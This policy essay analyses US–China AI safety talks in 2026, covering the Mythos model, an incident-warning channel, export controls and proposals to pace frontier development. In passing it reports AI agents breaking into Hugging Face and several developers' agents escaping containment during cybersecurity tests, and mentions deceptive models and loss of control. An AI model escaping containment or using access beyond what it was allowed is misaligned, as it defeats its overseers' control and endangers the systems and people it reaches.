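This is better evidence of a cause than anything the dialogues' organisers have produced. Serving officials named Mythos within weeks, and the timing of the administration's change in behaviour fits their account. But the officials were anonymous, and their account explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. According to CNAS, China had already raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, about six months before Mythos appeared, though the two leaders did not discuss it in depth.

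Although its writer takes part in unofficial talks, Geopolitechs argues that shocks usually move governments more than years of abstract debate do. Its examples include the Cuban missile crisis, which helped bring about the test ban, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international reporting of nuclear accidents.

Geopolitechs also suggests that Mythos would have been more alarming because several estimates put Chinese models only six to twelve months behind the best American ones. If China would soon have a model like Mythos, the United States could not keep such abilities from criminals by controlling American companies alone.

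But Mythos does not explain everything on the agenda. It was frightening mainly because of what it could do in a cyberattack. The topics the Wall Street Journal reported before the summit, as Geopolitechs summarises them, also included autonomous military systems and AI models that behave unexpectedly. American experts in unofficial talks had been recommending early-warning systems and incident reports for such behaviour. Officials could have taken the broader list from these experts, from their own advisers or from American AI companies.

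When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them, according to Xiao. CNAS notes that four American developers disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are probably one reason why Bessent went from talking in May about keeping models from outsiders to talking by the autumn about warning China of failures in American models.

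In September, a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade spread widely online. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic responded by again calling for the United States to coordinate an AI slowdown with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda.

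The two leaders agreed on measures that diplomats had been considering for months, rather than on a slowdown. Public alarm made it harder to leave AI off the agenda but did not determine what the two governments would do about it.

### Delay and lack of preparation

More unofficial dialogues on frontier safety would probably not have brought the official talks back much sooner. If Sullivan could not persuade the incoming Trump team, professors would have been unlikely to persuade it either.

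Unofficial dialogues might have made more difference before the Geneva talks. If the Chinese diplomats who attended had already spent a few days discussing loss of control with scientists they trusted, they might have been less quick to call it theoretical. But IDAIS already existed by then, so more meetings among scientists would have helped only if some of the scientists had also reached the foreign ministry officials who led the delegation.

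The narrow range of unofficial work matters more once a crisis has forced governments to act. After Chernobyl, for example, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in only five months. They could draw on guidelines on reportable events that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985, the year before the accident.

American and Chinese officials had no comparable text for AI in September 2026. Xiao had listed some types of events that might call for a warning, such as unexpected behaviour by a frontier model or a large failure in critical infrastructure, but had not specified how serious an event would have to be. The governments also gave no threshold when they announced the channel. Unofficial experts could have drafted a threshold years earlier, since Guest and Williams judged that rivals could safely discuss red lines and similar rules.

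A draft definition of a reportable AI incident would not have guaranteed an agreement. The Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though experts had discussed its principle for years and hardly anyone opposed it in public. Defining a reportable incident is more complicated, and both governments would have to persuade private companies to follow the definition. Officials now have to do this work after incidents have begun.

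## Arguments over giving frontier safety more room

The official AI dialogue has a broad title and hardly any public agenda, so specialists in both countries have argued about what it should cover. Much of their disagreement is about why either government would accept limits on its own AI industry.

### Limited talks and tighter export controls

Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. He accepts that neither country wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with a model's help. But he thinks Beijing worries far more about falling behind the United States and treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch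 up. He cites the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation complained about export controls.

He also points to China's distrust of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders have also had no experience comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, from which American and Soviet leaders learned caution. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had signed a hotline agreement and the limited test ban.

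McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could relax its export controls and hope that China kept its promises, or it could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese priorities. He prefers the third, "maximum pressure", which would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture advanced chips. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then want a deal that also limited American models, and would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating. In the meantime, he thinks any dialogue should cover only safety, not export controls.

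Kimmel considers nuclear weapons a better parallel for AI, and observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. If the parallel holds, a wider gap would make China race harder. McGuire's plan also requires Washington to accept limits when it needs them least. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president with a two-year lead might be even more reluctant.

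McGuire may also underrate Beijing's own reasons to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum on the May summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Chinese officials had at first treated Mythos as hype or a pretext for restrictions. They then began to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thought this fear gave Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

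Her account partly supports McGuire, since fear of American capabilities made Beijing more interested. But the fear came from one American model, and it is unclear whether more export controls would add to it. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, expected new controls to provoke retaliation. He wanted crisis channels and joint defensive work, and suggested that Washington consider helping China protect its critical infrastructure.

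### Shared threats first

Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues on AI, is more hopeful about talks than McGuire but agrees that chips should stay out of them. Singer would begin with extreme risks that neither government can contain alone, and with how to test models for them. These tests resemble crash tests for cars, except that a model can gain new abilities after its release as developers update it and users experiment. Both countries' tests are immature, so comparing methods could save them both time.

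Singer also says the two sides should not share a red team's prompts or any specialist knowledge, for instance in biology, that would make misuse easier.

A more ambitious proposal, "chips for safety", would have the United States ease its controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer wants Washington to reject such a deal, as it did in 2024, and considers a broad truce in AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Singer's article gives little argument for this, but McGuire's case against relaxing the controls applies. China could use the chips to build stronger models, and the United States could only hope that China kept its promises and did not use those models against American interests. The trade would also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures it might otherwise adopt for its own protection.

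The best argument for the deal is that it offers China something it wants, though by 2026 this was uncertain. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, but Lee reports that Beijing delayed purchases while officials debated whether they would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. Chinese AI companies still want the computing power, but their government may not be willing to make safety commitments to get it.

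Kimmel also favours starting small, with a working group on one or two subjects. Its members would begin with undemanding exchanges of information and later move on to technical and political cooperation. The approach has some Chinese support. *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) calls for "gradual, pragmatic, and modular" dialogue and names biosecurity and nuclear command as subjects.

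The danger is that the two governments will only ever discuss easy subjects, such as sharing information about terrorists, which does not require either to admit that one of its own companies has lost control of a model. Kimmel concedes that both may want to talk without acting, perhaps to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

### The pace of development

Others think the step-by-step approach is too slow for the technology. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for this view in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks. "Pacing" means moderating the speed of AI development so that people have time to learn how to control the results. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had recently signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts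 to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it did not define how pacing would work.

A company can support slowing AI development and still want to win the race. Anthropic has also argued that a good outcome depends partly on where developers build the most capable systems first, and it wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for the rules.

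The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries can discuss pacing without trusting each other. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten Communist Party rule. The Party probably thinks it has Chinese laboratories under control and is more afraid of an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. The think tank wanted American officials to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, answer Chinese questions, and then ask directly whether China would discuss pacing.

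It also proposed five results for the talks. The governments had announced little that matched them by early December.

| Proposed result | What the governments had announced |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The incident channel, with no public threshold for using it |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to pace development | Nothing |
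| A regular working group on pacing that includes scientists, companies and safety groups | A dialogue on "risks and benefits", with no public mention of pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and control should be public | Nothing |
| A joint presidential statement on misalignment and loss of control | No joint statement on either risk |

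Bessent had already given the standard American objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress hoped that Chinese cooperation might change this. But Beijing had reason to be suspicious too, because a slowdown agreed while China is behind could make the American lead permanent. Kimmel warns that Chinese officials may see such proposals as a covert way to contain their country's rise, and gives the example of Plan A, a scenario that includes a pause in AI training by 2029. Giving priority to the pace of AI development could therefore make them more suspicious of easier subjects too.

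The think tank also argues for publishing safety research. It says better methods of control give nobody a lasting advantage, and that the United States might benefit even if it alone published them, since Chinese developers could build them into their open models. But some safety methods also make a model more useful, as Guest and Williams pointed out about training with human feedback, so someone would have to decide which papers were safe to release.

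Despite these objections, the two governments could still adopt one part of the plan and agree on what evidence would justify slowing down, without agreeing to slow down now. They would have to decide which model behaviours are dangerous enough to matter, which is much the same work they need to do to set a threshold for the incident channel.

### Equal treatment and export controls

Many Chinese writers argue that the two countries cannot discuss safety while ignoring the chip dispute. In a commentary on 1 June 2026, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a new frontier for cooperation and said that ensuring it benefits humanity was the two countries' greatest common interest in the field. It also accused some Americans of seeking to "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" AI through investment limits, chip controls and restrictions on cloud computing (translation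 from Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

*US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (Trivium China, 2026) evidently treats the commentary as setting terms. But the newspaper called the controls an obstacle to cooperation and did not make lifting them a precondition for talks.

Chinese analysts explain the connection in terms of trust. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told People's Daily Online (2026) that the abuse of security arguments had made countries less able to cooperate on safety standards and risk assessment. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably hesitate to compare test results with US specialists while the US is trying to cut off its chips, because Washington could use any weakness they found to justify new restrictions.

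In an article that Tsinghua CISS republished in September, Xiao Qian feared that exchanges over the security of each other's AI could undermine the dialogue. She gave recent examples. American officials had considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had then banned its staff from using Claude.

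The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian was blunter before the September talks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, it wanted the United States to prove, before any "substantive" discussion, that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted all parties to jointly draw the line between security threats and technological competition.

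The Center for American Progress replied that Washington had already met much of the demand for equal rules. The US government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt from the federal release framework. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal framework is secret, so Chinese officials have good reason to ask for more evidence.

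The demand concerning chips is a weaker argument for withholding cooperation on safety. China would benefit from preventing a biological attack whether or not its companies could buy the best American chips. Its government has also been willing to keep the subjects apart. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, although Beijing had sought to reopen these more consistently than any other issue. Eight days later, China publicly welcomed the new dialogue, The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

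### Whether narrow talks widen

Singer and Kimmel both hope that modest talks will lead to more ambitious ones. Cold War history only partly supports this hope. The Cuban missile crisis prompted both the hotline and the test ban, so the hotline may have contributed little to the ban. A narrow agreement can also leave the harder part of a problem unaddressed for a long time. The test ban did not cover underground explosions, which the two superpowers continued for more than 25 years.

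The closest US–China case is military AI. McGuire called nuclear launch decisions "likely a class of one" because he thought neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" of any kind. This reported agreement, which took only two years, is some evidence against McGuire's view.

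But the wider promise may not restrict either military much. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. If an officer can spend only a few seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI, both armed forces could comply and keep most of the advantages McGuire had in mind. The wider promise is also still limited to military AI.

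Bessent's aims also widened between May and November, but only after the summer's escapes. The governments had not first completed any agreement on terrorists, so events seem to have done more than earlier agreements to bring harder subjects into the talks.

Easier subjects tend to get staff and dates first, though there is no clear case of officials refusing to discuss a frontier risk because they had already dealt with an easier one. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, said that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned a working group on agriculture. Neither government has clearly confirmed that the AI exchange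 due the same month took place. Organisers who want narrow talks to widen could set a date for the harder subject when they agree on the easier one.

### Suspended and unused channels

Kimmel's examples and the history of the AI dialogue show that earlier channels failed for reasons other than chip restrictions, which suggests that disputes over chips are not the main threat to safety talks.

| Year | Channel | What happened | Main cause |
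|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Official contacts | Major pullback | NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade |
| 2001 | Official contacts | Major pullback | Collision between an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese jet |
| 2015 | Pledge against commercial hacking | Soon failed | Neither side trusted the other to judge intent |
| 2022 | Military, law enforcement and climate talks | China suspended them | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
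| 2023 | Defence telephone link | The Chinese military did not connect an American call | The spy balloon incident |
| 2025 | Second round of official AI talks | Did not go ahead as planned | The new US administration's lack of interest |

Chips may have contributed to the last failure, but researchers at Fudan University date the missed second round to Trump's return to office.

A more direct test came on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because it saw a high risk that the chips would end up in China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's response. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US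 restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later, and they discussed AI.

The dispute could have damaged relations between US and Chinese officials more than relations between the two presidents. China would have lost little by postponing the next AI exchange in retaliation, but there is no public evidence that it did so.

The record is less encouraging for the argument that shared threats will keep the two countries talking. Both stood to gain from cooperating on climate change, but China suspended those talks. Keeping chips off the agenda would not protect an AI dialogue from being suspended in a crisis over Taiwan, when the incident channel would matter most. Regular test messages between technical staff would at least show whether the other side was still responding.

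### The cost of another meeting

Time is scarcest when the two countries' leaders meet. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, so ten minutes on the risk of losing control of AI would have taken a sixth of the meeting. They also had other subjects to discuss, including trade, farm purchases and Iran.

A technical working group would take much less of Bessent and He Lifeng's time. They would still have to approve the results, but they would not need to attend every session. The group's members could meet by video, as the Board of Trade did, and most would be people who test or regulate models rather than negotiate tariffs.

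Unofficial dialogues face a harder choice because their organisers have only a few days together and limited money. If the Brookings and Tsinghua teams took a day from nuclear command to discuss deceptive AI models, they could weaken their work on the subject where they have the best claim to progress. A separate meeting for scientists would avoid this, but a foundation would have to pay for it.

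The other side may also ask for something in return for spending more time on frontier safety. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers", but also to discuss unemployment and inequality. If every session on frontier risk required a matching session on development, the agenda would grow but frontier safety's share of it would not.

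Even McGuire thinks a safety dialogue could build relationships and help prepare for later negotiations. He and Singer disagree mostly about how hard Washington should press China on chips in the meantime.
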